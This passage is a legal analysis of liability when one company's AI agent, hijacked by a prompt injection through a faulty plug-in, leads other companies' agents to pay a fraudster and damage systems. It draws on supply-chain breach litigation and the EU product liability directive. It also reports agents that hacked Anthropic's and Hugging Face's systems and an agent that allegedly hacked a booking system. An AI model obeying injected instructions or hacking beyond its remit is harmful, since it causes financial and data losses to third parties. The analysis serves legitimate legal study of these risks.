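Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments about the economic loss rule. She described both companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule. That reasoning would also count against B, unless B could show that it had no real chance to negotiate.

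News outlets disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today reported that the judge had dismissed most of it and that the contract would probably cap any damages in the single-digit millions, a figure that Carlinsky predicted and no court has adopted. At this stage a judge takes the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they could support a claim, and Georgia's test is especially generous to claimants. Delta has not yet proved gross negligence, and no court has decided whether the cap would apply if it did.

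When CrowdStrike reported on the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence. As of early December 2026, there was no known judgment on the cap. CrowdStrike recorded $18.1 million in expenses that quarter, net of insurance, from the outage and related matters. That total covers several lawsuits and government inquiries, but it is more than the company expects to owe Delta. A cap limits only the damages a supplier pays, so the supplier can spend much more than that on its defense.

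### B's claim against A

B lost $900,000. If it proves that A broke the contract and that the breach caused the payment, the cap limits its recovery to $200,000. B can't recover the other $700,000 unless it defeats the cap, so its lawyers will probably spend most of their effort on that.

A's 50% share of the fault won't do that, because the percentage compares A's fault with B's and P's and doesn't measure how badly A behaved. An ordinary oversight can make a company mostly to blame for a loss.

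B's case for gross negligence also looks weaker than Delta's, because CrowdStrike wrote and released its own update, while an attacker wrote the message that A's agent sent. B could not easily copy Delta's trespass claim either, since nobody at A knowingly entered B's systems.

Evidence that A had ignored a warning would improve B's position. Suppose P had published a fix for the plug-in months earlier and A's managers had decided not to install it, or a security tester had told them that an outsider could make the agent send instructions to customers. A court might then conclude that A had consciously left customers exposed. A New York judge could still find that this fell short of gross negligence, while a German judge might be easier to persuade. B would have to get the evidence from A's records.

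If English law applied and A had used its standard terms, B could instead argue that the cap was unreasonable. B would ask how much insurance A carried and whether A had offered a higher cap for a higher price. A would reply that B could have protected itself much more cheaply by having an employee approve large payments.

Even if the cap did not apply, B might recover less than $900,000, because a court could reduce the award to reflect B's share of the fault.

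### C's claims against B and A

C may have a weak contract claim against B, even though B's agent sent the message that damaged C's systems, because C is the supplier in their contract. Business contracts mostly set out what the supplier owes the customer, and B may have promised little beyond paying its invoices. C needs to find a relevant promise that B made, such as an acceptable-use policy that bans customers from sending harmful material, or a security clause that binds both sides.

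The strength of that promise matters more to C than anything else in the contract. If B promised outright not to send harmful instructions, it can't defend itself by showing that A's message deceived its agent. If B promised only reasonable efforts, C has to show that B's controls were poor. C could do so by pointing to the easy-to-add written warning from the *Mind Viruses* experiments, if B left it out.

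If C finds no express promise, it could ask a court to imply one. Judges are reluctant to add terms to business contracts, but B would find it awkward to argue that the companies never meant to rule out attacks on each other's systems. C must also prove that the message caused its damage, and no rule requires a court to presume this in C's favour. The EU proposed a presumption of causation for some AI claims but later dropped it, as Technology's Legal Edge notes.

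C should then check whether the contract limits B's liability. Suppliers sometimes draft a cap that protects only themselves, and if C did so, B could be liable for the whole $600,000. B would want to recover that amount from A. But a cap often applies to the total of all claims under a contract, in which case B could recover at most $200,000 from A for its own $900,000 loss and anything it paid to C combined.

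C has no contract with A, and under the privity rule, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The main exception is for contracts made for an outsider's benefit. US courts let an outsider sue if the parties intended to benefit it, but not if the benefit was incidental. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term appears to confer a benefit on that outsider, unless the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. A security promise to "B and its suppliers" might be enough for C, but a promise to B alone would not be. Many English commercial contracts exclude the Act.

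France goes further and lets an outsider base a tort claim on someone else's breach of contract. But in 2024 its highest civil court held that the contract's limits on liability can also apply to the outsider. C might therefore win against A in France but have its damages capped at $200,000. An English or American claimant who sues as a beneficiary of the contract is generally bound by its limits too.

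Another company can sometimes take over an existing claim. On 13 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court revived two suits in which insurers are trying to recover their policyholders' losses from a ransomware attack on the software company Blackbaud. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that the court found the insurers had adequately alleged a breach of the policyholders' contracts. If C's insurer paid for the repairs, it could similarly take over C's claim against B, but it would get no contract claim against A, because C never had one. B could also transfer its claim against A to C as part of a settlement, if B's contract with A allowed it, but that claim is worth at most $200,000 as long as the cap applies.

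Airline passengers affected by the CrowdStrike outage were in much the same position as C. They had no contract with the company and sued it for negligence and public nuisance over delayed and cancelled flights. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. The first court held that a federal statute on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims related to airline services (quoted in CrowdStrike, 2025). No such statute protects a company that tracks parcels, so the ruling poses little threat to C's claim.

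The private customer who spent $1,500 recovering photographs also has no contract with A, and Frankfurt Kurnit points out that terms agreed between businesses do not bind consumers. For the same reason, the cap in A's contract with B would not normally limit what C could recover from A in negligence.

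## Negligence claims and the software supply-chain precedents

C's best chance of making A pay for the $600,000 repairs is a negligence claim, which does not require a contract between them. C must prove duty, breach, causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates. A's two best defences are that a criminal caused the harm and that C lost only money.

There is no known ruling on harm between agents, so a judge would start from ordinary negligence law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* forecasts in detail how those rules would apply in that jurisdiction. This legal statement, published in final form in July 2026, covers non-deliberate harm and does not bind the courts. It mainly concludes that existing law is largely adequate for AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the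 tools to address AI harms* (2026).

### Whether A owed C a duty of care

In the United States, a company whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes a duty of care to anyone who might foreseeably suffer it. English courts rely on the categories of duty established in earlier cases and extend them only in small steps. Under either approach, C must be a foreseeable victim.

A did not need to know C's name to foresee the harm, though it would say that its agent exchanged messages only with B's and that nobody at A had heard of C. A tracks parcels for a retailer of photo gifts, so it could easily have guessed that another company might print the gifts. Researchers had also shown publicly that an injection can copy itself from one agent to the next. Legal experts quoted by Independent Tribune expect foreseeability to become easier to argue if autonomous agents hack companies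 more often. They were discussing AI labs, though, and A could say that a parcel-tracking company had less reason to follow such events.

### Reasonable care by A and by B

American judges sometimes weigh precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The losses in the running case total $1,501,500, so a $15,000 precaution would be worth taking if it reduced the probability of those losses by about one percentage point or more.

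A would say the risk was much smaller, since nobody had reported such an attack. At a probability of 0.1%, the formula justifies spending only about $1,500. But a fault in A's agent exposes every customer whose agent talks to it. If 50 customers could each cause or suffer losses of this size, the justified spending would rise to about $75,000, which should be enough to restrict the agent's messages to an order number, a status and a date. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a court would use this reasoning loosely.

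C could also criticise A's choice of plug-in. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply two existing American doctrines to AI agents. Negligent selection is failing to check an agent properly before giving it work, and negligent supervision is failing to monitor it afterwards. They think supervision fits better once an AI agent starts choosing other agents for parts of its task. A plug-in is not an agent, but C could similarly ask what A checked before choosing P's plug-in and whether anyone at A watched for security fixes afterwards.

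A could still be found negligent even if everyone in its business lets agents exchange free text, because common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

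C's claim against B is different because B's most obvious mistake, letting its agent pay large sums without an employee's approval, did C no harm. C has to show that B was careless in letting its agent pass on text from an outside company. B would say that A was a reputable supplier and that businesses routinely rely on their suppliers' messages. That is a fair reason for B's agent to believe that a parcel is late, but a poor one for letting the agent pass a delivery company's instructions to B's printer. B could have warned its agent about this in a paragraph.

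C may struggle to find out what went wrong inside either company. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to know. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, she said, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for a prompt injection, because a hostile message can get past a careful company's defences, whereas a working vehicle should hardly ever run a red light. C would still need some evidence about the precautions A took.

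### The attacker's crime

If the logs survive, factual causation should be the easier half of this step. The usual test is whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* also discusses it. C's systems would have been safe if A's agent had been able to send only three short fields, or if B's agent had not passed the message on. Both companies' conduct can meet the test, since a loss can have several causes.

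When several causes combine and nobody can say what would have happened without any one of them, English courts occasionally accept proof that the defendant materially contributed to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists material contribution among the points that the final legal statement expanded. C should not need to rely on this rule, because the harm reached C along a single path.

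A would then argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation between A's carelessness and C's loss. According to the summary of the English statement in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, independent bad actors who misuse AI break the chain, and neither the developer nor the professional who used the AI is liable. Applied literally, that would end C's claim. But the passage is about developers of general-purpose models. A developer whose language model is used by a fraudster to write convincing letters has not failed to keep anyone out, whereas C's complaint is that A skipped precautions whose whole purpose was to keep intruders out, and one got in.

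American courts often accept that argument. Under a widely used rule, someone else's crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of such a crime made the conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder attacked in the hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes and had let the building's security lapse. *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) applied similar reasoning to hackers. Thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court held that the group owed its staff a duty to protect the data, and that the theft did not remove this duty.

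English courts are more reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers broke into a disused cinema and started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, mainly because it did not know that anyone had been getting in. The judges said an owner could be liable if it knows about trespassers or creates an unusual danger that trespassers are likely to set off. C's claim in England would therefore depend heavily on whether A knew about the fault in P's plug-in, while in many American states evidence that A ought to have known would probably be enough.

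A could also blame B, whose agent sent the message that reached C. The classic answer to this argument is *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market, two stallholders each threw it away from themselves, and it put out Scott's eye. The court held Shepherd liable because the stallholders had reacted as frightened people would. B's agent likewise passed the danger on without anyone at B choosing to do so. But the stallholders had no time to think, while B had months to decide how its agent should treat outside messages. That difference is a reason to hold B liable as well, but it does not seem a good reason to excuse A.

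In a newer version of the argument, the AI's own decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) considers autonomous acts of an AI system, alongside misuse by outsiders, as possible intervening causes. A would have trouble using this argument here. Hidden instructions are dangerous because agents obey them, so an agent's obedience can hardly count as unforeseeable. In California, A would also have to explain why the state's ban on the autonomy defence did not apply.

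### The economic loss rule

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how the economic loss rule works. A contractor's digger cut the power cable that supplied a metal factory. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. The court awarded both sums but refused £1,767 for lost profit on four more batches that the factory could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's property.

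C's $600,000 is the cost of repairing its systems, so C will say that A's carelessness damaged its property. A will reply that the machines still work and only their data and software changed. Courts have disagreed about whether such changes count as property damage, mostly in other kinds of case. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because deleting files had altered the magnetic particles on the disks. In *America Online v. St. Paul* (2003), an American insurance dispute, a federal appeals court held that faulty software which corrupted customers' data had not damaged tangible property. The court compared this to forgetting the combination to a lock, which makes the lock useless but does not damage it.

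C's position may depend on where it kept the photographs. If they were on its own servers, it can argue that the attack altered its disks. If C rented storage from a cloud provider, the disks belong to someone else, and in England a claimant generally cannot recover for damage to property it neither owned nor possessed.

If C's loss counts as purely financial, C can recover it in negligence only under an exception. The main exception in England is a special relationship between the parties, which usually arises because the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* identifies the same requirement in the draft legal statement. A and C never dealt with each other, so C's claim would probably fail.

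Two cases about stolen payment cards show how much American states differ. In both, the banks that issued the cards paid for replacements and refunds, then sued a company they had no direct contract with.

- **Schnucks (2018):** Hackers took details of about 2.4 million cards from a grocery chain. A federal appeals court applied Illinois and Missouri law and rejected the banks' negligence claims. The banks and the shops all belonged to card networks, and the court thought that the networks' contracts should decide who bore the loss.
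- **Heartland (2013):** A different appeals court applied New Jersey law and let card-issuing banks pursue a payment processor at an early stage of the case. The processor knew which group of companies would suffer if its security failed, so liability would not be boundless, and the banks might otherwise have had no remedy.

A would rely on *Schnucks*, because A and C are also linked by contracts with a company in the middle. But the card networks' compensation rules bound every member, and no similar rules bind A, B and C. On the facts, C looks more like the banks in *Heartland*. *Dittman* would also help C, because the Pennsylvania court held that the economic loss rule does not block a claim for financial loss if the duty comes from general law rather than a contract.

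Courts usually hold businesses to the deal they made, so B would find it harder to recover its purely financial loss of $900,000 in negligence. Delta did get a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike past this rule, but only at an early stage of the case.

### Poisoned software: SolarWinds and LiteLLM

Customers of compromised software suppliers have been in much the same position as B and C. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

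The best-known claims against SolarWinds concerned what it had told investors. Shareholders sued, and the company settled for $26 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* (2025) explains that the SEC alleged deliberate or reckless fraud, whereas its earlier cases had mostly involved negligence or weak disclosure controls. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but kept the claims about a security statement on the company's website.

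The SEC dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025). Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025), called this an exercise of discretion that did not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. The dismissal therefore gives very little guidance on how much care a software company owes its customers, and there is no known ruling on a negligence claim by an Orion customer. In October 2024, four Orion customers themselves agreed to pay the SEC nearly $7 million in total for playing down the attack's effect on them.

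The 2026 attack on LiteLLM used a similar method. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call language models from many suppliers in the same way. According to a timeline from the security company Datadog, reported in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, the attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, on 19 March, LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a communications library, on 27 March. The malicious code exposed credentials and keys. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000.

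One of the affected companies was Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models for companies such as OpenAI. It confirmed the incident and described itself as one of thousands of victims, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* counted at least four class actions against Mercor, with claims including negligence and breach of implied contract, and reported that Meta had paused its work with the company. In one of the suits, the plaintiff, Gill, wants to represent everyone in the country whose data the breach exposed, more than 40,000 people according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. There is no known ruling or payment in these cases.

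The plaintiffs had clear reasons to sue Mercor, because they had given it their data and it has money. To win a negligence claim over LiteLLM, they would have to show that the volunteers and small company behind the free library owed them a duty. The disclaimer in the MIT License, which covers most of LiteLLM's code, would not normally bind people who never used the software.

### A flaw in shared software: MOVEit

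The litigation over MOVEit, a file transfer product from Progress Software, is the most useful precedent because it involves companies at every level of the supply chain. In May 2023 a criminal group found a flaw that Progress did not know about and used it to copy files from organisations that used the product. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and 90 million affected people. Many of those people had never dealt with a MOVEit user, but their bank or pension fund had passed their data to one.

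The claims went to a single federal judge in Massachusetts, Allison Burroughs. Defendants include Progress, the organisations that ran MOVEit, and companies that had passed data to those organisations. In December 2024 Burroughs ruled that most of the plaintiffs had suffered enough harm to sue. On 31 July 2025 she ruled on a set of test complaints and let the litigation continue to discovery. *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), by Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents the plaintiffs, quotes her finding that they had plausibly alleged a breach of duty by the organisations that used MOVEit directly.

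Those organisations had not written the faulty code and could not have known about the flaw, but they still had to defend their own precautions, such as how long they kept files on the system. Likewise, B could not expect to escape a claim just by showing that the attack came from A.

The known payments so far have come from Progress's customers and the companies those customers served. Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* records two proposed settlements from 2026. In March a family-owned Nebraska bank agreed to pay $2.4 million. In April Bank of America and its accountants, EY, agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, about $12.50 each before legal fees. EY had used MOVEit for files containing Bank of America's customer data, so Progress, EY and Bank of America had roughly the same positions as A, B and C. Settlements do not create law, and a company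 may pay a few million dollars just to avoid a trial.

There is no known judgment on whether Progress was negligent. In October 2023, the company told investors that it had received formal letters from 23 customers and others, some saying that they would ask Progress to cover their losses. It also said that an insurer had given notice of a claim.

The case against Progress is stronger in one respect than a prompt injection case would be, because the flaw allowed SQL injection, which developers know how to prevent. C should therefore focus on the plug-in fault and the unrestricted message format, and say less about the model.

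### Stolen access: Salesloft Drift and the Anthropic intrusion

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to companies for their websites. To record sales enquiries, it held access tokens for its customers' accounts with Salesforce and other services. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes how a group that Google calls UNC6395 stole these tokens in August 2025, copied large amounts of data from many customers' Salesforce systems, and searched it for more credentials. According to TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued*, Google later warned that every token stored in or connected to Drift might be compromised, not only those for Salesforce. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected.

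The suit that follows the chain most closely is against Salesloft itself. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports that it began in a Georgia federal court in October 2025 on behalf of more than 72,000 people. They had dealt with real estate businesses that used software from AppFolio, the other defendant. The plaintiffs are thus several steps from the company that lost the tokens, further than C is from A. No known ruling addresses whether Salesloft owed them a duty.

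Salesforce faces many more suits, but they are a poor guide to the Drift breach because most seem to concern other attacks. Criminals had spent much of 2025 tricking employees of Salesforce's customers into giving them access. MLex's case summary, *Salesforce*, dates the breach to 28 July and puts the number of affected businesses at more than 700. That number matches Google's estimate for Drift, but the date is before the Drift thefts, so the summary has probably merged separate incidents.

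Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) counted 14 suits against Salesforce by September 2025, some of which also named customers such as TransUnion and Farmers Insurance. Salesforce says nobody breached its own platform. Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports that in December a panel of federal judges refused to combine the Salesforce suits nationally, noting that most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce, let alone blame a common weakness in its platform.

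In January 2026, a judge in northern California consolidated 13 data breach suits there involving Salesforce, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce asked the court in May to dismiss the combined complaint, and a hearing was set for 29 October (docket, *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). The result was not publicly known as of early December.

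A more recent intrusion has produced no known lawsuit. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that agents run by the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

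Unlike C, an Anthropic customer that suffered a loss could sue Cathedral directly, because the intruder's identity is known. The customer might then never need to test whether the third-party software company owed it a duty.

Businesses also have reasons to settle these disputes privately. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for every execution trace from the agents that hacked it, plus $100 million worth of computing power. When The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had agreed to neither. C might sensibly start by asking A for its logs before deciding whether to sue.

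### Where the comparison fails

In these breaches, as in the running case, customers trusted one supplier, and an attacker who compromised that supplier reached many of them at once. The breaches differ from the running case in what the customer's own system had to do before harm occurred.

| Incident | What happened on the customer's side |
|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The customer installed an update that carried the supplier's genuine signature |
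| LiteLLM | The customer's software loaded an infected package |
| MOVEit | The customer ran the faulty product, and the attacker broke in through it |
| Salesloft Drift | The customer's Salesforce account accepted a genuine token |
| Running case | B's agent read a message, treated part of it as instructions, paid a fraudster and forwarded the text |

Malicious code in an update runs in much the same way on every machine that can run it, but the effect of a message on an AI agent depends on how the agent interprets it, so two agents can react differently to the same words. Company A could show that another customer's agent received the same message and ignored it, which would be strong evidence that Company B set up its agent badly. SolarWinds could hardly have made a similar argument about a customer that installed a signed update.

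This makes B's conduct part of the cause, but A remains a cause too. If a con artist's letter persuades one clerk in ten to pay, the letter still caused that clerk's payment. In practice, B's conduct affects how much it can recover. Most American states and England reduce a careless claimant's damages. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant whose own negligence contributed to the loss usually recovers nothing, so B's negligence claim could fail there. C avoids this problem because it was not at fault.

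Victims would also find it harder to sue together. Each victim's agent would have its own model, permissions and standing instructions, so a court might need separate evidence about every agent. The federal panel refused to combine the Salesforce suits because it saw separate attacks with different facts, and suits over agents could be kept apart for the same reason.

### Strict liability or negligence

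If the law held A strictly liable for its agent, C would not have to prove that A made a mistake. Gabison and Xian describe the scholarly case for applying strict liability to AI failures. Agents are opaque, and a user can rarely find a defect or change how the agent works, so the loss should fall on the provider, who can usually avoid it more cheaply. Providers object that they cannot predict how customers will use an agent and cannot price the risk. The running case partly supports the providers, because B could have prevented the $900,000 payment more cheaply than A.

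Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users should divide such risks by contract once the law has made clear who is liable without one. A and B can do this, but A cannot negotiate with every company that its customers' agents might contact, including C. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore matters most to victims without a contract.

Negligence also leaves some losses with people who did nothing wrong. Under English law, according to Slaughter and May, whoever suffers a loss bears it if nobody is at fault. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a company that pays only when it is careless has little reason to cut back an activity that remains risky even when done carefully. Under strict liability, A would have to count the remaining risk when deciding whether a tracking agent needs to exchange messages with other agents at all. But strict liability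 might also lead companies to give up useful connections. Ryan Calo's prediction that judges will not impose strict liability on AI they consider useful rests on a similar concern.

Negligence claims are also impractical for small losses. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Few people would pay an expert to prove carelessness over a loss that small. Strict liability would remove the need for that proof and make such claims cheap enough to bring, although a simple complaints process might work as well.

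The best argument for a negligence rule is that harm between agents often involves more than one careless company. If company A had to pay for all the harm its agent set off, whether or not A was careless, company B would have less reason to control its own agent. Legislators could address this by reducing B's damages when B was careless. Courts would then still have to judge B's conduct, though not A's, so making A pay regardless of fault would save less time than it first appears.

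Calo also thinks that negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The supplier breaches offer only modest support for this. Six years after the SolarWinds attack, no court is known to have ruled on what the company owed its customers, and the known MOVEit settlements come from organisations that did not write the faulty code. But years of litigation are expensive even for a defendant that never loses, and the cost may have changed behaviour in ways that would not appear in court records.

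Strict liability might not help C as much as its supporters expect. In older English cases on the escape of dangerous things, a defendant could avoid strict liability by showing that a stranger had deliberately caused the escape. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded the shop below, and the owner of the building did not have to pay. Unless a new law removed that defence, A could use it against C, because an attacker took control of A's agent.

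A better compromise might be to keep negligence but require the company whose agent sent the harmful message to prove that it took reasonable care. C could then win without A's logs, and A would need good logs to defend itself. The claimant normally has to prove carelessness, so this would be a significant change, and A would object that it too was the victim of a crime. But unlike C, A knows what its agent could send and why it chose the plug-in.

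## Product liability claims in Europe and the United States

New EU rules extending strict product liability to software take effect on 9 December 2026. They would help the customer who paid $1,500 to recover corrupted photographs, but not B or C. C would have a better chance under American law, although courts there have not agreed that software is a product.

### The revised EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether a program could be a product. The new rules apply to products that a company places on the EU market, or first uses there in its business, after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

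The 1985 rules still govern older products, so for some years a claim may depend on when the vendor released its agent. An agent counts as newly released if an update or continuous learning substantially changes it, so a vendor that keeps improving its agent will probably come under the new rules before long.

An EU directive works through national legislation, and many countries are late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their laws. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken initial steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Other countries may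 also have finished since the survey.

In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because a directive binds states, not private parties. Courts must still read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. For simplicity, the customer in the running case lives in Germany, and all the agents came into use after 8 December 2026.

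### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for such purposes.

B and C therefore recover nothing under the directive. Both are companies, and C's systems are professional property. The directive also excludes purely financial losses such as B's $900,000, so a consumer whose shopping agent paid a fraudster $900 would have no claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

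The customer has a much stronger claim, because the photographs were private and the directive expressly covers the cost of restoring data. If C had restored them free of charge, there would have been no loss to compensate. If the customer had also used them to advertise a small business, the claim would fail, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work. It does cover property, such as a laptop, that someone uses both at home and for work. The EU says the stricter rule on data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

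If C pays the customer's $1,500, C or its insurer may be able to take over the customer's claim. That would recover the $1,500 but none of the $600,000.

The usual argument for excluding businesses is that they can protect themselves with contracts and insurance. That is reasonable for B, which agreed to A's liability cap. It is less convincing for C, which could have bought insurance but had no chance to negotiate with A. The directive leaves national contract and negligence law in place, so C keeps any claims it already had under those laws.

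### Manufacturers, components and open-source software

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, but information is not. A's hostile message therefore cannot count as a defective product, and the customer has to show that the agent that sent it was defective.

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, puts its own name on one that someone else made, or develops one for its own use. A is clearly the manufacturer of the delivery-tracking agent. B and C are also manufacturers if they built their own agents, even though they never sold them. Januschewsky thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, which seems right. But a firm that builds its own agent for the same job probably does.

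C could be liable even though it bears none of the fault in the running case, because strict liability does not depend on fault and C's agent damaged the photographs. C might reply that it sold a printing and storage service, and the directive does not cover services as such. That reply is weaker if C built software to provide the service, because a product falls under the directive once it is first used commercially.

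A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to someone else doing so. The component's maker is liable as well. Because A connected P's plug-in to its agent, the customer can hold both A and P liable for the fault in the plug-in. The same rules could apply to the supplier of the language model, since the agent cannot work without the model, but the customer would have to show that the model was defective.

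The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If P were a volunteer who had posted the plug-in on a code-sharing site, P would not be liable, but A still would be, because A put the plug-in into a commercial product. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. A free tool on a company's website is harder to classify. Januschewsky, who is preparing to test a first app for other users, tentatively concludes that the tool's connection to the business matters more than the fact that it is free. The directive's definitions support that view because they cover commercial supply "free of charge".

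### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so A's promises to B do not determine whether its product is defective. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so A could not escape liability with a notice that its agent might pass on hidden instructions.

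Several of the factors that courts must consider suit AI agents well:

- the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to this one
- any ability to learn or acquire new features after release
- safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, some of which come from the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act
- the time at which the product left the manufacturer's control.

The European Union states in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer therefore has a weak defence if it argues that it never programmed its agent to behave as it did.

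The security hole in P's plug-in is the easiest defect to prove, because the preamble gives a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example of a defect. The customer has a harder case against C's agent, which had no such hole and obeyed a hidden instruction. C could argue that the public cannot expect an agent to resist every prompt injection if nobody knows how to build one that does. The customer would answer that the public can still expect an agent that reads outside messages to be unable to ruin stored photographs.

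The customer's answer seems better to me than C's, but a court could accept either. If it sides with C, private victims bear the losses from attacks that get past a well-designed agent. If it sides with the customer, companies will have to pay for those losses or restrict what their agents can do. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, also expects that courts will have to work out when a software fault gives rise to damages.

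### Disclosure and presumptions

The customer has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which would normally be impossible without the companies' records. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which might mean compiling a new document from thousands of log entries. Reed Smith considers these disclosure rules a significant change in countries where parties have traditionally had little access to each other's files.

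If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is the kind that the defect typically causes.

The presumption most useful to the customer applies when proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The customer then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives the example of having to explain how an AI system works internally, which the customer would not have to do even to show that proof was difficult. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to use, according to Reed Smith,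 though the directive may not permit that. The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions.

These rules only partly repair the broken attribution chain. The directive gives the claimant and the defendant a right to disclosure only from each other, and national law governs access to anyone else's records. A customer who sues only C may be unable to get A's logs, so suing both is safer. A defendant also has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. If A routinely deleted its logs before the claim, the customer may get neither the logs nor the presumption, unless a law required A's agent to keep the logs.

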